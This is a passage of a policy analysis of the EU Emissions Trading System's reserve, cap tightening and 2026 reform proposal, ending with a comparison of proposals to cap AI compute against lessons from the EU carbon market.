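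Perino also pointed out that the new rules affected earlier cuts. An allowance that a company saved in 2012 and still held in 2019 raised the count as much as one saved in 2018. Colmer and colleagues estimate that French manufacturers cut 27 million tonnes in Phase II, and part of that cut may therefore have become permanent years later.

The temporary change has lasted longer than some researchers expected. An earlier simulation by Perino and Willner projected that the surplus would be below 833 million by 2023, but the actual surplus was still 1,023 million at the end of 2025. The authorities applied the 24% rate to each of the seven counts from 2018 to 2024, which would remove 85% of the million allowances in the example.

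The middle band that legislators added in 2023 made the effect of a closure even more dependent on timing. One more spare allowance now changes the next year's auctions as follows:

- With more than 1,096 million allowances in circulation, the authorities withhold 0.24 of an allowance more.
- Between 833 and 1,096 million, they withhold one more.
- Between 400 and 833 million, they withhold nothing more.

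The count for 2025 was in the middle band, so an extra 1 million spare allowances at the end of that year reduces the next round of auctions by the full 1 million.

These calculations assume that companies bank every allowance the coal plant no longer needs. In practice, the lower allowance price leads other companies to emit a little more, so the surplus grows by less than a million allowances and the authorities withhold fewer.

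### Why a cut announced for later can raise emissions

Governments usually announce the closure of coal plants years in advance. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, show that such an announcement can raise total emissions. Their basic model has two periods. Companies bank allowances in the first period for use in the second, and the authorities cut the second period's supply by a fixed share of the amount banked:

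total emissions = original supply in both periods − share × allowances banked

Anything that leads companies to bank less therefore raises total emissions. Suppose the share is 75%, and a government announces in the first period that it will close a plant in the second, which will free 1 million allowances. Companies now expect allowances to be cheaper later. They have less reason to save them, so the price falls at once and they emit more. If emissions respond equally to the price in both periods, the effects are:

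- Emissions in the first period rise by 800,000 tonnes, so companies bank 800,000 fewer allowances.
- The authorities cancel 600,000 fewer allowances, which is 75% of 800,000.
- In the second period, the closed plant emits 1 million tonnes less and other plants emit 800,000 tonnes more, a net fall of 200,000.
- Total emissions rise by 600,000 tonnes.

If the government had closed the plant in the first period instead, total emissions would have fallen by 600,000 tonnes. Write *d* for the share that the authorities cancel. Let *g* be the response of second-period emissions to a given percentage change in the price, divided by the response of first-period emissions. For each tonne of reduced demand, the general results are:

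- a cut made now lowers total emissions by *dg* / (*g* + 1 − *d*);
- a cut announced now for later raises them by *d* / (*g* + 1 − *d*).

With no cancellation, *d* is zero and neither an immediate cut nor an announced one changes total emissions, which is the waterbed effect. If the authorities cancel one allowance for every extra one banked, *d* is 1. An immediate cut then lowers total emissions by its full amount, but an announced cut raises them by 1/*g* times its size. If emissions respond more strongly to the price today than they will later, *g* is below 1 and the increase is larger than the announced cut.

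Gerlagh and colleagues then simulated the EU system year by year under the 2018 rules. A cut of 1 million tonnes in 2020 lowered total emissions by 0.97 million tonnes. This is more than Perino estimated, mainly because the simulated authorities kept withholding allowances until 2048. When a government announced in 2020 that it would make a cut of the same size in 2048 or later, total emissions rose by 0.86 million tonnes. They rose by less when the government announced the cut in 2025 or 2030, because companies had already banked allowances in the years before. A surprise cut after 2048 did not change total emissions.

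Keeping closures secret would be a poor solution, because early announcements are still useful for workers, investors and grid operators. Gerlagh and colleagues suggest that when a government announces a cut in emissions, the supply of allowances should be reduced by the same amount, through either a steeper EU cap or national cancellation. If a government closes a plant that would have used 1 million allowances and withdraws 1 million from its own auctions in the same year, the surplus and the price stay the same and total emissions fall by 1 million tonnes.

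Silbye and Sørensen (2018), in *Towards a more efficient European carbon market*, conclude that national cancellation may be largely ineffective. This applies when a country cancels allowances without also closing a plant. Cancelling a million allowances this way shrinks the surplus, so the authorities withhold fewer allowances, which undoes most of the reduction.

Governments can easily miscalculate how many allowances to cancel when they combine the two policies. At the time of Gerlagh and colleagues' study, Germany planned to cancel allowances as it closed coal plants and to take the reserve's cancellations into account. Suppose the closures free 1 million allowances, and Germany cancels only 250,000 because it expects the reserve to remove the other 750,000. Germany's cancellations leave 750,000 in the surplus, and the reserve removes 75% of those, or 562,500. The total reduction is 812,500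 rather than 1 million.

### Why simulations disagree about cancellation

Researchers need a model of company behaviour to predict how many allowances will eventually become invalid. *The Long-Term Impact of the Market Stability Reserve on the EU Emission Trading System* (Bruninx, Ovaere and Delarue, 2020) models investment in power stations over 45 years. The table compares its central estimate with those of the two other teams. All three teams assume that companies plan rationally for the whole life of the system.

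| Simulation | Cost of cutting emissions | Price in 2019 | Total cancelled (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perino and Willner | Rises along a simple quadratic curve | Not given by Bruninx and colleagues | 1.7 |
| Gerlagh and colleagues | Calibrated to prices before and after the reform | €21 | 6.9 |
| Bruninx and colleagues | Detailed power sector, with very expensive final cuts | €27.40 | 13 |

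The estimates of 1.7 and 13 billion cancelled allowances differ mainly because they assume different costs for the last emissions cuts. If eliminating the final emissions is very expensive, far-sighted companies save allowances for that time. This enlarges today's surplus, which leads the authorities to cancel more. When Bruninx and colleagues put the simple cost curve into their model, cancellation fell to 2.7 billion. A curve that rises steeply towards the end gave 10.9 billion.

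Bruninx and colleagues estimated that the reserve would cancel between 5.6 and 17.8 billion allowances, depending on what they assumed about technology costs, electricity demand and the return that companies require. The 2018 reform had also made the cap fall faster. Without that change, the reserve would have cancelled only 4.1 billion allowances in their central case, because companies would have expected less scarcity and banked fewer.

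Gerlagh and colleagues chose their cost curve to make the model give €21 with the reserve and €7.50 without it, so the match with the market does not test the model. The simulated prices from Bruninx and colleagues are better evidence, because they built their cost curve from data on power plants and industry. In their model, the reforms raised the 2019 price from €6.80 to €27.40. That is close to the actual rise, but it does not show that traders were looking 45 years ahead.

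Actual cancellation has already passed the lowest estimate. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* (2026) puts it at about 3.4 billion allowances since 2023, whereas Gerlagh and colleagues expected 3.6 billion by 2030. Reaching 13 billion would require cancelling another 9.6 billion, nearly three times the total cap for 2031–2040 under current law. Legislators later cut the cap much more sharply than under the rules that Bruninx and colleagues simulated, so the gap does not show that their model was wrong. Osorio, Tietjen and colleagues consider the reserve together with a tighter cap of this kind in *Reviewing the Market Stability Reserve in light of more ambitious EU ETS emission targets*.

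Once the surplus is known, calculating how many allowances will be withheld and cancelled requires no assumption about companies' foresight. If the surplus is a million higher on 31 December, the rule determines how many fewer allowances the authorities will auction. Foresight affects how much the surplus changes. It has some influence on the effect of an immediate closure, and the effect of an announced closure depends on it entirely. If no company looks ahead, none banks fewer allowances after the announcement, and the paradox does not occur.

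The same reasoning applies to recessions. *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan* (Bruninx and Ovaere, 2022) concludes that the fall in demand during the pandemic should have had little effect on the price and instead lowered total emissions. After the financial crisis, by contrast, companies could save every spare allowance, and the authorities cancelled none in response.

### How far ahead traders look

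Traders clearly look ahead to some extent. The allowance price stayed below €10 from 2012 until early 2018, then tripled to more than €20 in the first year after the EU agreed to strengthen the reserve. The authorities started withholding allowances only in 2019, and the first allowances lost their validity in 2023. Quemin (2020) attributes the price rise mainly to the tighter long-term supply under the 2018 reform.

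But traders did not need to think about the 2040s to react this way. With a surplus of 1,750 million allowances and the new 24% rate, the authorities would withhold 420 million in the first year and nearly 1 billion over three years, if nothing else changed. A power company buying allowances to cover electricity it had sold three years ahead would therefore have had good reason to pay more.

The weak response to the original 2015 law is just as ambiguous. Far-sighted traders should have ignored a reserve that only postponed auctions, because the total supply stayed the same. Traders who looked only three years ahead would have ignored it too, because withholding was four years away. Traders who doubted the EU would keep to its rules also had a reason not to react.

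Futures prices don't settle the question either. Gerlagh and colleagues note that a contract for December 2026 cost only 7.2% more than one for December 2021, or about 1.4% a year. The small gap shows that traders compare prices five years apart, since anyone can buy an allowance and store it. But a mistake in predicting scarcity in 2040 would move both prices together, so the gap doesn't show how well traders predict it.

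A shorter horizon would probably weaken the paradox without removing it. If companies look only ten years ahead, a closure that a government has announced for 2045 does not affect their behaviour until 2035, when it has much the same effect as an announcement made that year. The risk is greater for a coal plant due to close in five years than for a climate target set for 2050, provided the authorities are still withholding allowances when companies begin to react.

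### What the 700 million threshold changes

At the start of 2026 the reserve was already full under the old threshold of 400 million allowances, so any additional allowances withheld were cancelled. The agreement to raise the threshold to 700 million allows the next 300 million to stay in the reserve. Whether they return to the market depends on future surpluses and legislation.

If the reserve later exceeds 700 million allowances, withholding a million extra now will still lead to a million more being cancelled then. Graichen and colleagues estimate that the reserve would hold about 800 million by the end of 2030 without invalidation, which suggests that this could happen. But if the reserve stays below the threshold, the authorities will cancel nothing. A plant closure will then add allowances to the reserve without permanently removing them from the system. The announced-cut paradox will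 also weaken, because companies that bank fewer allowances will no longer reduce cancellations.

Allowances stored in the reserve do not automatically become emissions. Graichen and colleagues expect the surplus to stay too large for any releases before 2040 under the Commission's July proposal. They project that from 2033 the surplus will exceed the declining upper threshold, so the authorities would be adding allowances to the reserve. The effect of closing a coal plant in 2026 could then depend on whether legislators in the 2040s cancel the stored allowances or sell them.

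## 2018–2026: Tightening the cap, and the proposal to slow it after 2030

Legislators can also change total emissions directly, by changing how fast the cap falls. They have done so twice since 2018, speeding up the decline both times. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the decline from 2031.

### Equal steps and growing percentages

As in Phase III, the linear reduction factor applies to a fixed base, so the cap falls in equal steps. The 2018 revision raised the factor from 1.74% to 2.2%, starting in 2021. The 2023 revision raised it to 4.3% for 2024–2027 and 4.4% from 2028.

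The caps that Graichen and colleagues calculate for plants in the 27 EU countries imply a base of about 1.9 billion allowances. The Phase III base was larger, at about 2.2 billion, because it included the UK. With the smaller base, each percentage point of the reduction factor lowers the cap by about 19 million allowances a year. A factor of 2.2% therefore removes about 42 million a year, 4.3% about 82 million and 4.4% about 84 million.

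These annual cuts soon become large relative to the cap. Between 2029 and 2030, the cap for these plants falls by 10%, from 838 million to 754 million allowances. If the factor stayed at 4.4%, the same annual cut of 84 million would halve the cap between 2037 and 2038 and bring it to zero in 2039.

### The one-off cuts of 2024 and 2026

The 2018 revision tightened the cap modestly, removing about 480 million more allowances over Phase IV than a reduction factor of 1.74% would have. In 2021 the EU raised its economy-wide target for 2030 from a 40% cut in emissions to 55%, and the cap was no longer consistent with the target. Legislators responded in 2023 by raising the trading system's own target from 43% below 2005 levels to 62%.

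Besides the steeper factor, EU lawmakers used rebasing, a one-time cut that also lowers the cap in every later year. The directive in force removes 90 million allowances in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026. It also adds 78.4 million in 2024 for shipping, which joined the system that year. Ships need allowances for their own emissions, so this addition did not loosen the cap for factories and power stations.

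The table shows the two measures separately. Its values are calculated backwards from Graichen and colleagues' figure for 2030 and exclude ships, aircraft and countries outside the EU.

| Cap for plants, in millions | Factor stays at 2.2% | Steeper factor only | Steeper factor and rebasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| 2024 | 1,408 | 1,368 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 1,366 | 1,286 | 1,196 |
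| 2026 | 1,324 | 1,204 | 1,087 |
| 2027 | 1,282 | 1,122 | 1,005 |
| 2028 | 1,241 | 1,039 | 922 |
| 2029 | 1,199 | 955 | 838 |
| 2030 | 1,157 | 871 | 754 |

The one-off cuts total only 117 million allowances, but each also lowers the cap in every later year, so together they remove about 765 million by 2030. The steeper factor removes about 1,130 million, mostly towards the end of the decade.

Legislators could not wait for the next trading period, because the new target was for 2030. With the old reduction factor, the cap that year would have been about 400 million allowances too high. They could have reached a 2030 cap of 754 million without rebasing, but they would have needed a factor of about 5.2% from 2024, and more allowances would have entered the market in the meantime. Emissions were already well below the cap, so a lower starting level did not force companies to make sudden cuts.

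The drawback was that companies had planned for Phase IV under different rules. In 2004 the Commission had stopped governments from correcting individual plants' allowances during a period, on the grounds that investors needed certainty. Changing the cap is fairer because it affects everyone equally, but it is no easier to predict.

### What the Commission proposed for 2031–2040

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed a factor of 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% from 2036. If the EU cannot buy enough good international credits, the factor from 2036 would be 2.7%. The same arithmetic gives the following caps for plants in the EU.

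| Cap for plants, in millions | Present law, 4.4% | Proposal, 3.7% then 1.7% | Fallback, 3.7% then 2.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 754 | 754 | 754 |
| 2033 | 503 | 543 | 543 |
| 2035 | 335 | 402 | 402 |
| 2038 | 84 | 304 | 247 |
| 2040 | 0 | 240 | 144 |
| Total, 2031–2040 | about 3,020 | about 4,230 | about 3,950 |
| First year at zero | 2039 | 2048 | 2043 |

Three further measures would add allowances or change what backs them. The simplest is the investment scheme for 2028–2030, funded with 400 million allowances. According to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) by ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets, companies would receive a fixed premium for cutting emissions, first come, first served. They would have to post a bond, which they would lose if they did not finish the project.

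### Credits bought by the Commission

The EU's 2040 target is a 90% net cut in emissions from 1990 levels, of which international credits can supply up to five percentage points. The proposal would use up to 260 million credits in 2036–2040 to justify a higher cap in the trading system. Lowering the factor from 2.7% to 1.7% would add 19 million allowances in 2036, 38 million in 2037 and so on, for a five-year total of about 285 million, roughly the number of credits.

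CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* reports that manufacturers would buy the credits themselves, as they did in Phases II and III. According to ICAP and Graichen et al., however, the Commission would buy the credits with the proceeds from auctioning up to 260 million allowances from the cap, and companies would surrender only allowances.

Suppose an allowance sells for €80 and a credit costs €30. In Phase II, a plant that surrendered the credit and sold its spare allowance would have kept the €50 difference. Under the proposal, the €50 would go to the Industrial Decarbonisation Bank. Buying credits centrally would also prevent a rush like the one before the ban on industrial gas credits, because companies would not control when credits are used.

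Slowing the cap's decline does not by itself ensure that a credit represents a real cut in emissions. The Commission would have to report on the supply and quality of credits by January 2033, and if they proved inadequate, the cap's linear reduction factor would be 2.7% from 2036. Graichen and colleagues welcome this fallback but object to the trading system's share of the credits. It would get 37% of all the credits that the climate law allows, although it would account for only 29% of the EU's gross emissions in 2040, leaving fewer credits for farming, transport and buildings.

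### Removals that may cost too much

The Commission would also auction 250 million allowances on top of the cap and use the money to pay for permanent removals of carbon dioxide. Companies would capture the gas from the air or from burning biomass and store it underground. If there was enough money, they would remove a tonne for every extra tonne that factories emitted.

Selling the extra allowances probably won't raise enough money to pay for an equal amount of removals. In the Commission's own modelling, capturing a tonne of CO2 from biomass costs €171 in 2030 and €148 in 2040, and capturing a tonne from the air costs €518 and €251. The proposal supplements the 250 million extra allowances with a contingency of 10 million, taken from within the cap. At an allowance price of €100, all 260 million would raise €26 billion. Even at €148 a tonne, this would pay for only 176 million tonnes of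 removals, 74 million fewer than the extra allowances. The allowance price would have to reach about €142 to close the gap.

Dwyer reports that Ottmar Edenhofer, director of the Potsdam Institute, calls the scheme a credible long-term framework for investment in removals. He may be right that the industry needs a guaranteed buyer, but Graichen and colleagues are right that the extra allowances are certain while the removals are not. Legislators could solve this by releasing the allowances only as the Commission signs contracts for removals, and paying any extra cost from other funds.

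### The balance of 7,300 million against 5,400 million

Graichen and colleagues added up all the potential supply to the market in 2031–2040. Unlike the tables above, their balance covers ships, aircraft and the non-EU participants.

| Source of allowances, 2031–2040 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Cap under present law | 3,500 |
| Slower decline | 1,600 |
| Allowances to fund removals | 250 |
| Investment scheme | 400 |
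| Surplus in the market at the end of 2030 | 600 |
| Market Stability Reserve | 1,000 |
| Total | about 7,300 |
| Emissions on a path to the 2040 target | 5,400 |

Supply would exceed these emissions by 35% because of the allowances on top of the cap and those left over from earlier periods. The new cap itself, at about 5,100 million, is slightly below the emissions figure of 5,400 million.

The balance rests on several assumptions:

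- Legislators adopt the whole proposal, apart from its extension to waste incineration, which the calculation leaves out.
- Invalidation ends on 1 January 2027. The October agreement to keep it would remove about 100 million of the allowances in the table.
- Companies do not draw on the new entrants' reserve. The figure for the Market Stability Reserve includes 200 million allowances that the proposal would leave there.
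- The Commission auctions the investment scheme's allowances during 2030–2039, and borrows against the revenue to pay companies earlier.

Graichen and colleagues describe the total as theoretical because not all the allowances in the Market Stability Reserve would return to the market. They project no releases before 2040. Excluding the reserve gives a better estimate of what companies could use, about 6,350 million allowances, or 18% above the emissions path. They calculate that if these extra allowances reached the market gradually, emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap.

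The 5,400 million tonnes is also a target path, not a forecast of what companies would emit at a given price. The comparison therefore shows that the rules would permit more emissions than the path allows, but not how far the price would fall. If companies would emit 6,350 million tonnes at €70 an allowance, the price could stay near €70 and the EU would still miss its path.

### Why slow down at all

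The European Commission argues that legislators chose the annual reduction rates of 4.3% and 4.4% to meet the 2030 target. It says that keeping this pace would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than the climate law requires, and it does not consider this realistic for the decade after 2030. Some industrial emissions, such as those from making cement, are much harder to eliminate than emissions from coal power.

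Industry mainly complains about cost. According to Європейська правда's *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026), European companies pay four times the world average for their carbon dioxide emissions and say their economic survival depends on reform. In March 2026, ten governments including Italy, Hungary and Poland called the system an "existential risk" to key industries. S&P Global (2026) reports that the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, pointed to foreign subsidies and dumping. Tightening the cap more slowly is a poorly targeted response to unfair trade, because it also lowers costs for power stations that face almost no foreign competition.

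The balance partly supports the Commission's proposal. Under present law, the cap and the surplus would supply about 4,100 million allowances, 1,300 million fewer than the emissions path would require. The Market Stability Reserve could make up only part of the difference. But the path assumes that domestic emissions fall by only 85% by 2040, as the Commission proposes, so it already includes some of the slowdown it might be used to justify. The Commission also wants to add 2,250 million allowances, much more than the shortfall.

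Dwyer reports that, among critics, the environmental group WWF expects 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects 1.4 billion. Both figures are plausible counts of the additional allowances, depending on which measures are included, but companies may not use all the allowances by 2040, so the extra emissions by then may be lower.

Graichen and colleagues would keep the factor at 4.4% until at least 2035. The remaining coal plants are due to close in those years, so emissions should fall quickly anyway. This seems a sensible compromise because it would get the cheaper cuts first and let legislators slow the decline later, when most of the remaining emissions come from industry.

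### Negotiations at the end of November 2026

Peter Liese, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, wants the cap to fall more slowly than the Commission proposes until 2035 and faster afterwards. Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme* (2026) reports that his draft sets the factor at 3.4% until 2035 and 2.3% afterwards. For plants in the EU, this would put the cap at about 430 million in 2035, compared with the Commission's 402 million, and at 211 million in 2040, compared with 240 million. Over the decade, his draft would issue only about 60 million more allowances than the Commission's version, so its main effect would be to give companies relief sooner and require more of them later, when a future Parliament could change the rules again.

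The Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens have tabled nearly identical amendments for a faster decline, according to UA.News' *Three European Parliament groups oppose weakening ETS*. Alexandr Vondra's conservative group has offered to work with Liese's if the reform becomes more favourable to industry. Some Polish, Spanish and Italian members of Liese's group already find his draft too green.

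Environment ministers discussed the proposal on 12 October. On 29 November Ireland, which chairs the Council, sent governments a compromise text that left the most difficult question, the date when industry must reach zero emissions, to a ministers' meeting starting on 11 December. Tin Tức's *EU tiến gần thỏa thuận cải tổ thị trường carbon* describes two concessions in the text. Companies that receive fewer than 20,000 allowances a year, about 30% of the total, would not have to reinvest the value of their free allowances. Governments would have to spend 40% of their auction revenue on decarbonising industry instead of 50%. Parliament was due to vote in mid-December.

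The cap may depend on a dispute over the separate trading system for heating and road fuels, which Poland wants to postpone from 2028 to 2030 or make voluntary. RMF FM's *Szykuje się gigantyczny spór o ETS2. Polska zablokuje porozumienie?* reports that none of Ireland's three compromise texts mentioned this demand, and that Poland claims to have enough allies to block a deal. Ten governments had earlier asked to reopen the fuel system. Together they represent roughly 35% of the EU's population, about the minimum for a blocking minority, so Ireland might break the coalition by winning over one or two of them.

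### Whether anyone believes a cap for 2040

An allowance cost nearly €93 in mid-January 2026. By March the price had dropped by almost €30, as leaders of large member states called for major changes to the system. No law had changed, so the drop suggests that traders thought the cap might really be loosened in the 2030s. Energy prices also spiked in 2026 because of the US–Iran war, so politics may not explain the whole drop.

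On the day of the proposal, the price rose by 2% before settling at about €79. In September it was around €85. The Commission wanted to add some 2 billion allowances, so the price should have fallen if traders had still fully believed in the 4.4% path. They had probably already expected a slowdown, and some may have feared a worse one.

Traders have also priced allowances too low. After the price slump of 2013, legislators tightened the cap twice. An allowance bought for €5 that summer and held until July 2026 returned about 24% a year.

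The Commission can reasonably say it is not breaking a promise, since legislators chose the 4.4% rate with 2030 in mind. The proposal also does not change the 2030 cap. However, governments and Parliament have provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive plants about 121 million more free allowances in 2026–2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*.

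But companies could only plan around the existing law. Suppose a steelmaker built a cleaner plant in 2025 that saves 1 million tonnes of emissions a year. If the slower cap lowers the allowance price by €20 for 15 years, the plant earns €20 million a year less than its owner expected, a loss with a present value of about €150 million at a 10% discount rate. Dozens of investment organisations made a similar point before the proposal, calling policy stability "the cheapest investment stimulus available to the EU".

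The Commission's defence also makes its new path less credible. If companies should have treated the 4.4% rate after 2030 as provisional, they have little reason to treat the 1.7% rate after 2036 as fixed. The proposal itself postpones part of the decision, since the report on credits in January 2033 would determine whether the cap in 2040 is 240 million or 144 million allowances. A company that decides in 2030 to build a furnace with a 20-year life would not yet know which cap to plan for.

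## 2025–2026: Proposals to cap AI compute, tested against the EU record

Some researchers want governments to cap compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run AI models, much as the EU caps emissions. A compute cap could limit either the number of specialised AI chips or the number of calculations companies do with them.

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

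Compute is convenient to regulate because advanced AI depends on it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, and because governments can track the hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent the development of AI that far surpasses humans, which they fear could cause human extinction. They would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims instead to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that badly designed controls on compute could harm privacy and the economy and centralise power.

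Limiting energy use and improving safety call for different caps, because total computation matters most for energy use, while the largest single training run may matter most for safety.

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only the running of models for customers, because they think a cap on training would harm research. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses about 10^27 operations a year to answer prompts, roughly as many as it takes to train a leading model. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances, which they could sell or bank:

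allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the energy an efficient company needs per operation. (Bornstein and Bedi give the benchmark in watts, which measure power, but a yearly allowance requires a unit of energy.) The assistance factor is normally 1, but it could be higher for a company that uses clean electricity and lower for one that has broken the rules.

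Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and the benchmark is 1 unit of energy per unit of computation. Both receive 100 allowances. If the first company needs 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20, while if the second needs 1.25, it must buy 25.

If both companies double their computation, the formula eventually doubles their combined allowances from 200 to 400. The formula therefore sets no cap, although Bornstein and Bedi describe cap-and-trade as a system in which the total number of allowances limits emissions. To hold the total at 200, the authorities would need something like the EU's correction factor, which would halve every grant in this case.

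Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use less computation under their system. In their model, more computation *x* makes an AI model more accurate but costs *a* per operation. The number *k* describes how quickly accuracy improves, and *b* is the price of the allowances for one operation. The most profitable amounts of computation are:

- without the system: *x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k* + 1))
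- with the system: *x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7. The size of the grant does not affect the result, just as it did not affect emissions at plants A and B.

But the proof assumes a fixed grant, while the allocation formula ties the grant to output. For each operation it performs, a company that exactly matches the benchmark would earn enough future allowances to cover another. Apart from the delay, this cancels the cost of the allowance it used, so the company has little reason to compute less. The proof therefore supports a fixed cap with fixed grants better than it supports the proposed formula.

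The definition of output causes another problem. A cement works receives allowances for clinker, a useful product, but an AI company would receive them for the calculations themselves. If it found a way to answer the same prompts with half the operations, its measured output would halve and it would eventually lose half of its allowances. The proposal would therefore penalise efficient software, even though its benchmark rewards efficient chips and Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for this kind of saving. Counting answers instead of operations would help, although a company could then inflate its count with trivial answers.

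A company with no past output receives no allowances, and the proposal has no reserve for newcomers. The size threshold reduces this problem, because a start-up needs no allowances while it is small. Fast growth would still be a problem under the EU's two-year average, which Bornstein and Bedi mention as an example. If a company's output rises from 10 units to 100 in a year, the average is 55, so it would have to buy almost half of the allowances it needs to stay at 100. Such growth is rare among cement companies but much more common among AI companies.

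### Auctioned permits under a growing cap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around a recommended policy, Plan A, in which the US and China delay AI that far exceeds human abilities from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries let their production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US has a cap equivalent to 5 billion H100s, along with 80 million robots. According to the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend.

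Rodriguez and Cox give a stricter limit of one doubling a year in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. The two limits may apply to different stages of the plan or to different quantities. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies the starting amount by 1,024, while annual doubling multiplies it by 32.

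Auctions avoid many of the EU's difficulties with free allocation because the authorities need no record of past output, no reserve for newcomers and no rule for companies that close. A newcomer can buy permits on the same terms as an established company if it can afford them. In Plan A a permit for one robot costs around $200,000, so a company starting with 1,000 robots would need about $200 million for permits alone. Rich companies might also buy permits to keep rivals out. The authorities could discourage this by limiting how many permits each buyer may hold.

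Selling robot permits would raise far more than the EU's allowance auctions, which raised about €43 billion in 2025. If the US sold 80 million permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per resident. That is close to the $45,000 dividend that Plan A envisages for 2032.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give a reason to share this money widely. They expect compute, robots and other physical capital to limit growth once AI can do all essential work, and the owners of that capital to receive almost all income. They favour giving everyone a share of capital or an income financed by capital taxes. Free permits therefore seem like a mistake in such an economy, because they would give the value of the scarcity to companies that already own the chips.

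Plan A's main allocation problem is dividing the cap between the US and China, which have no agreed baseline. If the US owned 75% of the two countries' combined AI chips, it would receive 75% of the permits in a split by existing chips, 50% in an equal split and about 20% in a split by population. China leads in robots, so each country would probably want to count existing stocks only where it is ahead. EU governments could use verified emissions as a common starting point and compensate poorer states with extra auction rights. A similar exchange might help the US and China, such as letting each keep its lead in one of the two technologies.

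The authors of Plan A put the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

### One limit for every training run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any new training run above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23. Companies may carry out any number of smaller runs, so there is no total to divide into tradable allowances.

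Newcomers in principle face the same limits as everyone else, but companies may keep running their existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, and a newcomer could not legally train another on that scale. This resembles grandfathering, since whoever trained a large model before the treaty keeps the advantage. The effect is weaker for openly released models, because newcomers can use those too.

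A newcomer that wants to exceed 10^22 operations also needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either country could therefore hold back the other's companies, unless the treaty's dispute procedure prevented it.

The limits would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the ban would have to start at a lower level every year just to remain equally strict:

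| Years after the treaty starts | Equally strict limit on a training run, in operations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After just over four years, the ban would have to start at 10^22, the level above which runs originally needed only approval. The treaty also restricts research on algorithms, which should slow this progress.

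The head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both approve it, so either country can block a lasting reduction. The EU's cap keeps falling even when governments disagree. The treaty could do the same by lowering its limits automatically every year unless both countries agreed to stop. A fixed schedule would still not adjust for sudden advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

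Other proposals rely on regular reviews. Miotti and Wasil drafted an earlier treaty of this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil want governments to review the limit at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. At the estimated rate of progress, better algorithms would loosen the limit by about 20% in two months.

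| | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Energy for running models | Production of chips and robots | Size of each training run |
| Is there a fixed total? | No, unless the authorities add a correction factor | Yes, but it grows every year | No |
| Who receives permission | Companies with past output, free of charge | Buyers at auction | Anyone below the limits, with approval for larger runs |
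| How newcomers enter | They buy allowances | They buy permits | They follow the same limits |

### What could carry over from the EU

Bornstein and Bedi use the EU as a model but do not discuss its surplus of allowances, so most of what the EU record implies for compute has to be inferred.

Measuring before allocating is the easiest lesson to apply. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and move them into declared facilities. A government that wanted to issue allowances could first use such a register to measure how much computation companies perform. It should avoid announcing that the results will determine how many free allowances each company gets, because companies could then run pointless calculations to increase their share, even more easily than cement plants could make unwanted clinker.

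Missing a few facilities would matter more under a compute cap than in the EU, where a small error in total emissions changes the price only slightly. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. A hidden centre with 9,000 H100s, running at half speed, could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in less than three days.

The case for limiting how long companies can keep unused allowances is stronger for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does similar damage whether a plant emits it this year or next. But an AI company that received 100 allowances a year and saved them for three years could use 400 in the fourth, perhaps for one very large project. Making allowances expire after a year would prevent this, but the price might then collapse or spike at the end of each year, as the EU's first trading period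 showed. A limit on how many allowances a company can use at once would address the danger more directly. Carrying over allowances is less worrying in Bornstein and Bedi's system, which covers only the running of models and aims mainly to save energy.

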